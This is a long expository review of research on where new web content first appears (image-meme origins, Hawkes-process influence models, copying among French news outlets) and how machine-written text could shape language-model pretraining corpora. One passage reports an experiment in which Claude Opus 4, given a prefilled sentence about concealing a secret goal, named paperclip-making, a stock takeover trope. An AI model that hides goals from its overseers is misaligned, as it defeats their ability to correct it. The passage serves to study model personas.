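# Where new human text on the web comes from, and what machine-written text in those places does to language model pretraining

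## New text, web corpora and the path between them

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a common string of characters, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Developers train the model to do this on an enormous quantity of writing, and the largest source of that writing is the public web. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, language models had written almost none of the text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026 about 24% of the pages a web crawler can reach contained text that a model had written or edited.

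Much of the text on the web repeats something that first appeared elsewhere on it. A joke, a piece of advice or a political argument can start in one forum and then appear in dozens of others, in news articles and on sites that only copy. If a fairly small number of communities supply what the rest repeat, machine-written text in those communities could affect what later models learn more than its volume suggests. Whether it does depends on who writes first, what others copy, what reaches the training data and what a model learns from it. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately.

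### How a model learns from the web

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random values in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The training program feeds it a passage, compares its prediction at each position with the token that really came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the real token becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity to reduce is

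loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)].

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Over a whole corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If seven in ten replies to a certain kind of forum question are sympathetic and three in ten are scornful, the best prediction is a 70% chance of sympathy, regardless of how the developers would like people to behave. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) states the general result that, with enough representative data and complete training, the model's distribution approaches that of the human-written continuations in its corpus. Real models only approximate this limit.

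A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with chosen behaviour, using example dialogues and rewards for preferred answers, and it uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen documents.

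Pretraining text comes largely from web corpora, which developers make by crawling web pages, filtering them and removing duplicates. They usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of regular web crawls. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

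*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its web collection combines large crawls with separately gathered sources, including Wikipedia, the technology forum Hacker News and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The developers labelled 7.75 billion web documents, about 6.75 trillion tokens in all, by quality, topic and format. They trained four of the models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion were synthetic, meaning that the developers had deliberately generated them with language models. Developers know which text is synthetic when they generate it themselves, and they can control its variety and its share of the mixture, whereas a machine-written forum post usually enters the crawl without a label.

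### Why it matters who wrote the text

Knowing what a person is like makes it easier to predict what they will write next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a web forum, where a model has to represent the participants' goals, tempers and writing styles to continue a discussion well. They call such a representation a persona. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

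Some of their evidence is persuasive because it is odd. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When the researchers started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with a sentence about concealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in writing about machines that take over the world. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer, whereas the web contains plenty of stories with that plot. The three researchers, who published their account on the blog of Claude's developer, Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete the explanation is.

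If the account is roughly right, the assistant's character depends partly on whose writing the corpus contains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of many speakers' personas and warns that it may inherit values its developers never intended. Evidence that some preferences predate post-training comes from reward models, which developers build from existing language models and use to score answers during post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favour words related to communion, and it traces the difference to the pretrained models. Llama and Gemma differ in more than their training text, however, so the comparison does not isolate the influence of authors. In the controlled experiments of *How Does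 Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), post-training amplified imbalances of opinion in the corpus.

The people who write on the web are not a representative sample of humanity. English accounts for nearly half of a typical month's crawl, and Stoltz and colleagues note that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites in Common Crawl. About 7.7 million of the sites belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. The largest group of individuals worked in creative or media fields, as artists, designers or writers, for example. Most of the sites whose location the researchers could identify were in the United States or the United Kingdom. An "about" page describes whoever runs a site, so this method reveals little about the thousands of members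 who may post on a single forum.

### Three meanings of "new"

Three posts that appear on a gardening forum on the same day could each be new in a different sense. The first is an advertisement for slug pellets that a program has reworded. Its exact sentences exist nowhere else, but the product and the sales pitch are old. The second is a joke that a member has copied word for word from a 1950s almanac. Nobody has put the almanac online, so anyone tracking the joke across the web will record this forum as its starting point. In the third, a member proposes an explanation of slug damage that nobody has offered before, using phrases that every gardener uses.

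"New" can therefore refer to a word sequence, to the first observed posting of an item, or to conceptual novelty (a new idea, distinction or way of framing something). Word sequences are the easiest to check. A researcher breaks a text into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and searches a large corpus for each. But rare wording is a poor guide to anything else. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction written by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense alone, fitted its context and struck the reader as original. About 91% of the expressions in the quarter with the rarest word sequences failed that test. A quarter of the creative expressions had more ordinary wording than average, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here".

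A story can contain a striking phrase without containing a new idea. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) is more relevant to new ideas because it also covers problem-solving and research proposals. In that study too, texts with original ideas did not necessarily contain many unique n-grams.

To find where memes were first posted, Morina and Bernstein (2022), in *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes*, monitored public, English-language sites that mainly post memes (in their study, pictures with overlaid text). They used image search to discard pictures that had been online before the study began, and treated the earliest remaining posting as the origin. That origin is always provisional, because a meme that began in a private chat group is credited to the first public site where somebody reposts it, and a small site that the crawl missed gets no credit.

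No comparable tool measures conceptual novelty. One substitute uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) defines the semantic novelty of a model's output as the distance between its embedding and that of the most similar document in the training corpus. This measure would rightly give the reworded advertisement a low score, because it lies close to all the earlier ones, but would probably also underrate the gardener's explanation, which lies close to thousands of other posts about slugs. Asking a language model to judge whether an idea is new has not solved the problem either. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested judges built on six models and found their accuracy highly unstable under small changes to the instructions. Giving the judges search results or more time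 to reason helped only a little.

Studies of diffusion, the spread of content from one community to others, therefore measure first postings and influence, and conceptual novelty has to be inferred from them. Influence can be measured in text as well as in images. *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (2017) compares each parliamentary speech with the speeches just before and just after it. A speech scores high on "resonance" if it differs from those before it and resembles those after it. Many speeches that broke with the past were quickly forgotten, but some set a pattern that later speakers took up. A high score doesn't show that the idea was new, because the speaker may be repeating a pamphlet that everyone in the chamber has read. Similarly, a website whose posts others copy may have inventive members, or it may just have a large audience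 and users who repost quickly.

### From a post to a training corpus

The gardener's explanation can reach a language model in five steps. First, the gardener posts it on a forum, which is its originating community, meaning the place where an observer first finds it. Other people then copy it, argue with it or retell it, and each later appearance in another community is a diffusion event. Next, a crawler collects some of the pages that contain it. Filters select pages by language, apparent quality and other criteria, and deduplication removes repeated copies. Finally, a model trains on what remains. An upstream source is a community that starts many such chains, so that other communities regularly copy or discuss its new content.

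Copying multiplies a document across the web, and deduplication removes the copies. *K2-Horizon* ranked its sources and, where the same document occurred in several, kept the copy from the highest-ranking one. It ranked Stack Exchange above Common Crawl, so an answer that a hundred other sites have reprinted may enter the corpus once, from the site where it first appeared. Replies and retellings are different documents and can all stay. An upstream source may therefore contribute much more to a corpus through the discussion it provokes than through its own pages.

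A forum can contribute to a corpus without being crawled. If a gardening forum requires a login, Common Crawl will omit it, but an explanation posted there still reaches the corpus when a member repeats it on a public blog. Counting the tokens each website supplies therefore does not measure how much each community affects what a model learns.

### Flooding and displacement

Machine-written text can change the start of this path in two ways. Flooding happens when enough of it arrives in a community to change what a sample of posts looks like. Displacement happens when people stop writing there, perhaps because a chatbot now answers the questions they used to ask one another. *Good Question!* (2026) connects displacement with an older worry, the "paradox of reuse", that the more useful a community's content becomes elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit and add to it.

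An invented example shows how machine-written replies and the loss of human members interact. A forum receives 100 human replies a month, 70 sympathetic and 30 scornful. If programs add 100 sympathetic replies, 85% of the total is sympathetic, although the human members have not changed. If instead half the members leave, and scornful members are more likely to go, the forum might be left with 40 sympathetic replies and 10 scornful ones, which is 80% sympathetic without any machine-written text. If programs then add 50 sympathetic replies, the forum again receives 100 a month, so a count of posts would not reveal that 90% are sympathetic and half are machine-written.

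Developers can limit the risk of model collapse, the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on model output, by removing the machine-written posts they can recognise. But this filtering can't replace posts that people never wrote.

Both effects have some support in measurements of real communities. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release. They interpret this as displacement, with people taking easy questions to a chatbot instead. Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, shows a different pattern. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities and ruled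 out a fall in posts of more than 3.4% in the six months after the launch. Machine posts could have replaced human ones without changing the count, so they also ran a detector on posts from 2024 and 2025. The machine-written share had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. This comparison cancels out any rise common to both groups, so it does not show how much of Reddit's text is machine-written overall.

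The two effects can also occur together. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 words that language models overuse across 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, excluding Stack Overflow. On the third of sites where answers had received the fewest edits before ChatGPT, those words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words of similar frequency. Monthly answers roughly halved on the median site in that group. Vocabulary is indirect evidence, since people can pick up words from a chatbot without using it to write. But a crawler visiting those sites would have found fewer new answers than before, and a larger share of them would probably have been written with a model's help.

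## Where image memes first appear

Computers can match copies of a picture much more easily than versions of an idea, so some of the most detailed measurements of where web content starts are of image memes. Researchers usually ask whether memes come from the core of the web, the sites that many others link to, or from the periphery, the sites with few links. The answer indicates where a machine-written post would be most likely to be copied, but not how much machine-written text the core sites carry.

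In the popular account, memes start at the periphery. People credit 4chan, an anonymous image forum with very light moderation, with early memes such as LOLcats, much as they trace jazz to a few districts of New Orleans. Some sociologists of creative work instead favour positions between the periphery and the core, where people can pick up ideas from the periphery and carry them to a large audience. From this literature, Morina and Bernstein predicted that memes from core sites would lead to fewer diffusion events and that core sites would post less original material. The first prediction was mostly wrong, and the second was entirely wrong.

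### Thirty days of new memes

To find the sites, the researchers began with well-known sources of memes, including two subreddits (Reddit's topic-based forums), twelve Instagram accounts and the humour site 9GAG. They ran a Google reverse image search on each picture they collected, which returns the addresses of pages containing the same picture or a very similar one. Any website that turned up at least ten times became a candidate. Three paid workers then judged whether memes made up more than half of what the site posted, and flagged news sites, shops, adult sites, private pages and sites in other languages for removal. The researchers collected pictures from the sites that passed, ran the same search on them, and repeated the process until no new sites appeared. The crawl ran from October 2018 to February 2019 and found 88 communities.

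This study usually treats a whole website as one "community". Reddit is a single community, although the crawl covered 1,235 of its subreddits. Twitter (now X), with 929 accounts, and Facebook, with 1,119 public pages, are also one community each. The researchers added three forums by hand: The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, and two 4chan boards, the "random" board /b/ and the "politically incorrect" board /pol/. The majority-meme rule would have excluded these forums, but earlier work had attributed a large role to them.

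For 30 days in March and April 2019, the researchers downloaded every image these communities posted, about 3.3 million in total. They discarded images that had no text, had text in other languages or were rejected by a safe-search filter. They then used a second reverse image search to remove older memes, which left 906,481 images.

Many of these images were copies of one another. To group them, the researchers computed a perceptual hash for each image, a short code that changes little when someone crops, compresses or watermarks the image. They counted images with nearly identical codes as the same meme, which gave 683,556 memes. Because they could not tell who had copied from whom, they credited all of a meme's later postings in other communities to its originating community.

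The study groups memes by picture, so it is less informative about their words. If someone writes a new joke on a week-old picture from Reddit, the method counts the result as a copy of the Reddit meme, even though the caption would be new text for a language model later trained on it.

Only 13,404 memes, about 2% of the total, appeared in a second community. (The paper gives 1%, which is roughly the result of dividing by the number of images instead of memes.) Of the memes that spread, half first did so within 9.1 hours, and the median meme reached three other communities.

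### Which sites started them

To place each site between core and periphery, Morina and Bernstein used harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a reader can reach a site by following links. In its usual form, the score of site x is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x),

where the sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site from which no route exists adds nothing. If three sites link directly to a humour site and six more reach it in two steps, its score is 3 × 1 + 6 × ½ = 6. Morina and Bernstein took their scores from the link graph that Common Crawl had built for the whole web in the same period. They preferred the measure to PageRank, a better-known alternative, because spammers find it harder to manipulate, but PageRank gave them the same results.

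The highest-scoring tenth of communities originated 62% of all diffusion events, the next fifth about 20%, and the remaining 70% of communities about 18%. Only 56 of the 88 communities posted anything new during the month, so the top tenth is about six sites. Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram were among the highest-scoring. Reddit originated 26,576 events and Facebook 12,346. 4chan was in the middle band by score but originated the fourth-most events. Several peripheral sites originated none.

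Much of the 62% is due to the number of images posted on Reddit. The study's separate analysis of Reddit has 371,113 observations, against 906,481 for the whole web, so Reddit seems to have supplied about two-fifths of the images. A site with that many posts will start many copying chains even if its memes are no better than those on other sites.

The researchers therefore also estimated how widely an individual meme spreads, holding the site's audience and number of posts constant. Since nearly all memes have a count of zero, they used a zero-inflated negative binomial regression, which fits one equation for whether a meme belongs to a group that never spreads and another for how many copies the rest produce. For each standard deviation of additional centrality, the odds of belonging to the never-spreading group fell by about 44%, while the expected number of copies among the rest fell by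 about 12%. Memes from more central sites therefore spread more often but produced fewer copies when they did. The first effect is larger because so few memes spread at all. Multiplying the two suggests that a meme from a site one standard deviation more central would produce roughly one and a half times as many copies on average.

Memes from core sites were copied less than other memes but reached slightly more communities, so Morina and Bernstein's summary that core memes spread "less far" is true only of the number of copies. They also write at one point in their discussion section that peripheral memes were individually more likely to spread, which contradicts their regression table and abstract.

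Core communities were also more likely to post original content. The odds that a post was the first appearance of its meme rose by a factor of about 1.3 per standard deviation of centrality. About two-thirds of the memes reposted in intermediate and peripheral communities came from Facebook and Reddit, but about half of the memes reposted on Facebook and Reddit had started on smaller sites outside the core.

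A site's memes may spread because the site is central, or the site may have become central because people liked what it posted and linked to it. Morina and Bernstein say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

### The same question inside Reddit

Most earlier research had looked at a single platform, so Morina and Bernstein repeated their analysis within Reddit, treating each subreddit as a community. Because subreddits seldom link to one another, the researchers built the network from shared commenters instead of links. The strength of the connection from subreddit A to subreddit B is the share of A's commenters who also commented in B. If 75 of a small subreddit's 100 commenters also commented in a huge one, the connection from small to large has a strength of 0.75, while the connection in the other direction might be 0.001.

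The most central 10% of subreddits were the source of 69% of diffusion events, while the least central 70% were the source of only 10%. However, individual memes from central subreddits were less likely to leave their forum, but those that did leave produced more copies.

Morina and Bernstein take the reversal as a warning against generalising from one platform to the web. It might also come from the change of method. Shared commenters are a different kind of tie from hyperlinks, and the Reddit regression included both the number of posts and the number of original posts in each subreddit. Their estimated effects are very large and in opposite directions, which often happens when two variables are too closely related for a regression to separate their effects. The share of events that the core originated is the more reliable finding, because it appears in both analyses and doesn't depend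 on a regression.

A small subreddit can be peripheral within Reddit and still count as part of the core in the web-wide analysis, so the study's 62% includes memes from obscure forums on central websites. The web-wide result is the relevant one for deciding which websites to monitor, but it is little help in choosing which forums to read on them.

### What the crawl could have missed

The researchers tested how much missing small sites could matter by copying the most central communities, except Facebook and Reddit, and adding the copies to the data as peripheral sites that the crawl had missed. They had to add 30 copies before the bottom tenth of communities originated as many diffusion events as the top tenth. It is hard to believe that Google and the press both missed 30 public sites as productive as Twitter or Pinterest.

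Private communities are a more serious problem. The crawl could not access Facebook groups, Discord channels or the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Morina and Bernstein argue that including Facebook groups would only strengthen their result, since Facebook is already in the core. That argument doesn't cover memes that reach Reddit from small private chats. The sensitivity test adds missing sites to the data but leaves every existing meme with its recorded origin, so it cannot measure how common such memes are.

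The filters also removed some memes instead of attributing them to the wrong site. If a meme first appeared on a general-purpose forum and Google had indexed it there, the researchers dropped it from the sample when it reached a meme site. The study therefore describes memes that start on sites devoted to memes or on the three forums added by hand, and would miss a popular joke invented on a cooking forum.

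### Estimating influence from timing

A record of the first posting doesn't show who copied from whom afterwards. A second group of researchers studied this using a Hawkes process, a statistical model of events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the researchers' study, an event is someone posting a particular link or picture in one of several communities.

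Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, in *The Web Centipede* (2017), applied the model to news links. They divided time into short intervals and wrote the expected number of postings in community k during interval t as

λ(k, t) = λ₀(k) + Σⱼ Σₜ′ s(j, t′) · W(j→k) · G(j→k, t − t′),

where the sums run over all communities j and all earlier intervals t′. The first term, λ₀(k), is the background rate, the rate at which the item would appear in community k without any prompting from the communities in the model. It covers people who found the item themselves or saw it on a site that the researchers did not track. The count s(j, t′) is the number of postings in community j at the earlier time t′. Each of those postings gives community k an impulse, a temporary rise in its rate. The weight W(j→k) is the total number of extra postings in k that one posting in j produces on average, and G spreads that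 total over the following minutes and hours.

The researchers infer which posting prompted which from the posting rates, because they can't observe it directly. Suppose each posting of a meme on /pol/ leads on average to 0.1 postings on Twitter, and 60% of these come in the next hour. One /pol/ posting then adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to Twitter's rate for that hour. If Twitter's background rate is 0.02, the total is 0.08. When the meme appears on Twitter within the hour, the model gives a probability of 0.06/0.08, or 75%, that the /pol/ posting prompted it, and 25% that it came from Twitter's background rate.

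Responsibility can also pass along a chain. Suppose the meme now appears on Reddit, when the tweet contributes 0.03 to Reddit's rate, Reddit's background contributes 0.01 and the impulse from /pol/ has died away. The tweet gets 75% of the responsibility for the Reddit posting. But the tweet was itself 75% due to /pol/, so the probability that /pol/ is the root cause is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. The probability is 19% for Twitter and 25% for Reddit. The 2017 news study counted only single steps from one community to the next. The same group added root-cause attribution a year later, in its study of memes.

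The method infers influence from timing, so it can mistake a shared outside cause for copying. Suppose a televised debate produces a joke that people post on /pol/ within minutes and on Twitter within the hour. The two groups may never have seen each other's posts, but the sequence looks like copying. The background rate is meant to account for such outside influences. *Partial Mobilization* (2023), which applied Hawkes processes to Russian news outlets and the messaging service Telegram, gives it the same role. But the background rate in the formula is constant over time, so it can represent steady outside influence but not a sudden burst. The model is likely to treat part of any burst as influence between communities.

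### News links on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan

In the 2017 study, Zannettou and colleagues followed links to 45 mainstream news sites and 54 "alternative" ones, including Breitbart, Infowars and the Russian state outlet RT. They fitted the model to 7,725 links that appeared on Twitter, on /pol/ and in at least one of six subreddits between June 2016 and February 2017. Twitter was the largest outside source of links for most of the other communities. The_Donald and /pol/ together accounted for an estimated 4.7% of the alternative news links on Twitter and about 6% of the mainstream ones, which the researchers consider large shares for such small communities.

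These estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply. The researchers fitted a separate model to each link, using about 20 postings on average to estimate 64 weights, one for the influence of each of the eight communities on each community, including itself. The average weights all lie between about 0.04 and 0.08, except for Twitter's influence on itself. They may be this similar partly because of the estimation's starting assumptions, which have a large effect when data are scarce. If the weights are nearly equal, a community's estimated influence depends mostly on how many links its members posted.

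*The Web Centipede* also includes a simpler count of where links appeared first. Among alternative news links that appeared in all three places, the six subreddits had the link first in about half the cases, Twitter in 37% and 4chan's /pol/ in only 12%, even though the Hawkes model gave /pol/ a noticeable share of the influence. The Twitter data were a 1% sample with several gaps, so Twitter was probably first more often than this.

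### Memes that circulated on the fringe

*On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018) applied the improved attribution method to a much larger collection of 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts. The posts were made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network popular with users banned from other platforms.

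The researchers built their list of memes from only three communities: /pol/, The_Donald and Gab. They used perceptual hashes to group pictures wherever at least five were nearly alike. Between 63% and 69% of the pictures fitted no group, and many of those were probably one-off images rather than memes. The researchers then compared each group's most typical picture with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, and kept the roughly 12,600 groups that matched an entry. After that, they searched Twitter and the rest of Reddit for the same pictures. They fitted a Hawkes model to each group, estimating 25 weights from an average of about 250 postings, which is a firmer basis than the news study had.

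/pol/ was the largest outside source of memes for The_Donald, Gab and the rest of Reddit, measured as a share of each community's meme posts. The published figures imply that it was the root cause of about 16% of meme posts on The_Donald, 13% on Gab and 4% on the rest of Reddit, where Twitter was close behind at about 3.5%. Twitter got more of its memes from Reddit than from /pol/.

Each community was by far the largest source of its own meme posts. About 90% of those on Reddit, and a similar share on Twitter, traced back to people already on the platform, even though every meme in the study had circulated in fringe communities.

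The ranking changes if influence is measured per meme posted. For every 100 memes posted on The_Donald, the model attributed about 46 postings elsewhere to that subreddit. The figure was 12 for the rest of Reddit and 4 for /pol/. The last column below multiplies these rates by the number of memes posted.

| Community | Meme postings | Postings elsewhere per 100 memes | Total postings elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
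| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 | about 69,000 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 | about 43,000 |
| Reddit without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 | about 72,000 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 | about 38,000 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 | about 4,000 |

Zannettou and colleagues compare /pol/ to an evolutionary contest, in which users produce huge numbers of memes and only the fittest spread beyond it. Their figures are consistent with that account, but also with a forum whose members mostly repost pictures for one another, with no selection for quality. The study does not compare the memes that left /pol/ with those that stayed.

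The model may underestimate Twitter as a source of memes, because the researchers had nearly complete data for Reddit and /pol/ but only about 1% of tweets. If a meme spread on Twitter first and the early tweets fell outside the sample, the model would tend to attribute later postings to whichever community did appear in the data.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study gives fringe communities an important role, and the other finds that a few very large sites start most of what spreads, mainly because the studies chose memes differently. A meme that began on Twitter and never caught on at 4chan's /pol/, The_Donald or Gab could not enter the 2018 data. Zannettou and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to understand how fringe communities affect mainstream ones. Their results therefore cannot show what share of all memes comes from the fringe. The 2019 crawl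 included /pol/ and The_Donald but did not build its list of memes around them, and there 4chan ranked fourth among websites and The_Donald seventh among subreddits. The Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election ended during the month of the crawl, so a lack of political news does not explain their modest positions.

Zannettou and colleagues also separate The_Donald from the rest of Reddit, whereas Morina and Bernstein treat Reddit as one site. In the 2018 figures, the two parts of Reddit together account for about 90,000 postings on other sites, excluding what they copied from each other, compared with 69,000 for /pol/. So Reddit, the central website, had more influence than 4chan even among memes chosen because they circulated on the fringe. A complete set of tweets would probably have widened the gap, since Reddit had the stronger influence on Twitter.

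Despite its title, the 2018 study measures influence, in the sense of setting off a new round of postings, rather than where memes first appeared. Many of its memes, such as the cartoon character Pepe the Frog, were years old when the data began. If a Reddit user remembered Pepe and posted him without prompting, Reddit would count in the model as the root cause of that posting and any copies that followed. Morina and Bernstein, by contrast, excluded every picture that had been online before.

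Fringe forums matter more for some subjects. In the 2018 data, /pol/ was the root cause of about 8.7% of political meme postings on Reddit, compared with 3.2% of other meme postings. For memes that Know Your Meme had tagged as racist or antisemitic, its share was 6.4%, compared with 3.9% for the rest. Researchers studying political or hateful material therefore have more reason to sample such forums than the overall ranking implies. Even so, more than three-quarters of the political memes on Reddit, and nearly nine in ten of the racist ones, traced back to Reddit itself.

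In both studies, memes that start in private groups make public platforms look more inventive than they are. The Hawkes model, for instance, adds a meme from a closed chat to the background rate of whichever public community picks it up. Both studies also provide little evidence about other languages, because the 2019 crawl deliberately excluded non-English text and the 2018 memes had to match an English-language encyclopedia. They still support a fairly narrow conclusion, that among public, mostly English-language communities between 2016 and 2019, a few large platforms started more of the memes that spread than the forums with a reputation for inventing them.

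### TikTok, Discord and the years since 2019

Reddit closed The_Donald in 2020, and short videos have largely replaced captioned pictures. Know Your Meme records where each meme in its encyclopedia started, which gives a rough picture of how the sources have changed. Its *Where Do Memes Come From?* (2022) sampled 700 to 1,400 entries for each year from 2010. At the start, YouTube and 4chan each accounted for about a third of origins, and smaller websites and imageboards for the rest. By 2017 the share from small sites was almost negligible. Twitter reached 40% in 2019, when 4chan had fallen to about 2%. In 2021 Twitter and TikTok had about a third each, and in the first part of 2022 TikTok accounted for almost half and Twitter for 30%.

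For 2019, Know Your Meme and the crawl both place most meme origins on large platforms, but they rank those platforms differently. Know Your Meme attributes far more memes to Twitter than to any other platform, and a little over 10% to Reddit. In the crawl, Reddit came first and Facebook second, so Twitter was third at best. On Twitter, the crawl followed 929 accounts that specialised in memes, so it would have missed a joke that an ordinary user posted and thousands repeated. Know Your Meme's editors write about memes that have become famous, including videos and catchphrases, and they say that their coverage leans towards American and English-language material. *What is a meme, technically speaking?* (2023) compares collections from Know Your Meme, 4chan, TikTok and other sites, and argues that how each site arranges its material affects what counts as a meme there.

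Even when a meme's full history is known, its origin can be a matter of judgement. The picture of an overweight Bugs Bunny that became "Big Chungus" first spread on 4chan. In March 2018 a Reddit user combined it with the name, which a YouTube presenter had been using for years. The meme became famous only when another Reddit user reposted it that December. The encyclopedia's editors generally choose the first complete and recognisable version, which here would be the March Reddit post, whereas a method that matched only pictures would trace the meme to 4chan.

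More recent research covers some of the missing platforms but has not settled where memes start. *Contextualizing Internet Memes Across Social Media Platforms* (2023) compared Reddit with Discord, a network of chat servers. Four of the five most popular meme templates were the same on both, so at least some Discord communities use much the same pictures as the public web. This overlap in popularity does not show which platform had the templates first.

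*MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates one meme at a time. It checks the picture against a database of more than 21,000 Know Your Meme entries, runs reverse image and web searches if that is not enough, and writes a report on the meme's origin and spread. The researchers tested it on 100 memes from seven platforms, including TikTok, X and 4chan. Expert raters from the team gave its reports an average of 4.84 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.21 for a model that saw only the picture. A selected set of 100 memes is not enough to estimate what share of memes start on each platform, but such an agent could in principle investigate a random sample of thousands. Its answers would still depend on what search engines index and what Know Your Meme's editors have recorded.

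## Where news, new words and new ideas first appear

Most of the text that French news outlets copied from one another in 2013 came from large, central organisations. But the best-known study of new ideas found that they were more likely to come from the periphery. Both results can be right, because a source can supply most of what circulates without supplying most of what changes how people later write.

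### A year of French news

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020) covers what the main French news outlets published online in 2013. The fuller working paper (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017, revised 2019) includes 59 newspapers, 10 online-only outlets, 9 television channels, 7 radio stations, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the French dispatches of Reuters. Together, these sources published about 2.55 million documents.

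The researchers first identified which documents were about the same story. Their program turned each document into a list of numbers, one per word, with high numbers for words that were frequent in that document and rare in the rest. It then grouped documents with similar lists, and closed a group after 24 hours without a new document. The researchers kept groups of more than ten documents from at least two outlets. This gave 25,215 events, which lasted 41 hours and involved 15 outlets on average. As a check, they compared these events with the top stories that a European Commission news monitor had listed each day, and found 92% of those stories among them.

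Another program looked for copying within each event by comparing runs of five consecutive words. It counted a passage as copied if at least 100 characters matched an earlier document exactly, and credited the passage to the earliest document that contained it. If 2,400 characters of a newspaper's 3,000-character article match that morning's AFP dispatch, the article's originality rate is 20%.

A second outlet covered the story within 22 minutes in half of the events, within about four minutes in a quarter, and in under six seconds in a tenth. Such short delays are possible because some outlets publish AFP dispatches automatically. Articles published sooner also contained more copying, with an average originality rate of about 26% for the fastest twentieth of articles and 40% for the slowest.

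Measured in characters, 32.6% of the text about these events was original, the same share as if each original passage had appeared about three times. About 22% of the articles were entirely original, and 17% had almost no original text.

Cagé and colleagues summarise this by saying that only a third of online content is original, but they checked only the documents that belonged to an event. Those documents made up a third of the total and 40% of the text. The rest included local reports, opinion pieces and one-off features, which other outlets have less reason to copy. If all of the remaining text were original, about 73% of all the text the outlets published would be original.

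Two news agencies, AFP and Reuters, supplied roughly three-quarters of the copied text. Text from other organisations made up 61% of the average article, but only 16% when the researchers left out these two agencies. Copying from them is legitimate, since outlets pay for the right to reprint their dispatches.

However, an agency usually gets its information from someone else. The researchers classified every event by hand according to who had released the news. In 84.5% of events, the news was already public because it came from a government, the police, a company or another organisation, or concerned a sporting or cultural event. Another 8.4% were events with several witnesses, such as a plane crash. Only 7% came from an outlet's own reporting, and investigative journalism accounted for 1.3%. So if a ministry's press office drafts an announcement with a language model, any sentences that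 AFP keeps could appear on several news sites within minutes.

Exact matching also misses stories that journalists rewrite. The online newspaper Mediapart broke some of France's biggest political scandals, and other outlets often named it as their source. But it was not among the most copied, probably because its articles are long and competitors had to summarise them. Counts of copied text therefore underestimate the influence of outlets like Mediapart and overestimate that of agencies whose dispatches others reprint unchanged.

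### Blogs and social media

The French study left out blogs and social media. An earlier project, MemeTracker, compared blogs with news sites by following quoted phrases through around 900,000 articles and posts a day. Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg described the method in 2009. People often shorten or misquote what someone said, so the program linked each phrase to longer ones with nearly the same words, then cut the weaker links until the variants of each quote formed a separate group.

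Phrases typically peaked on blogs about 2.5 hours after they peaked in the news, according to a summary of Leskovec's talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2010). Zuckerman (2010), in *Jure Lescovec on Memetracker quantitative media analysis*, reported from the same talk that only 3.5% of phrases had moved from blogs to the news. A few blogs, including Talking Points Memo and the Huffington Post, were well ahead of the others, but they were run by professionals with the resources to follow stories.

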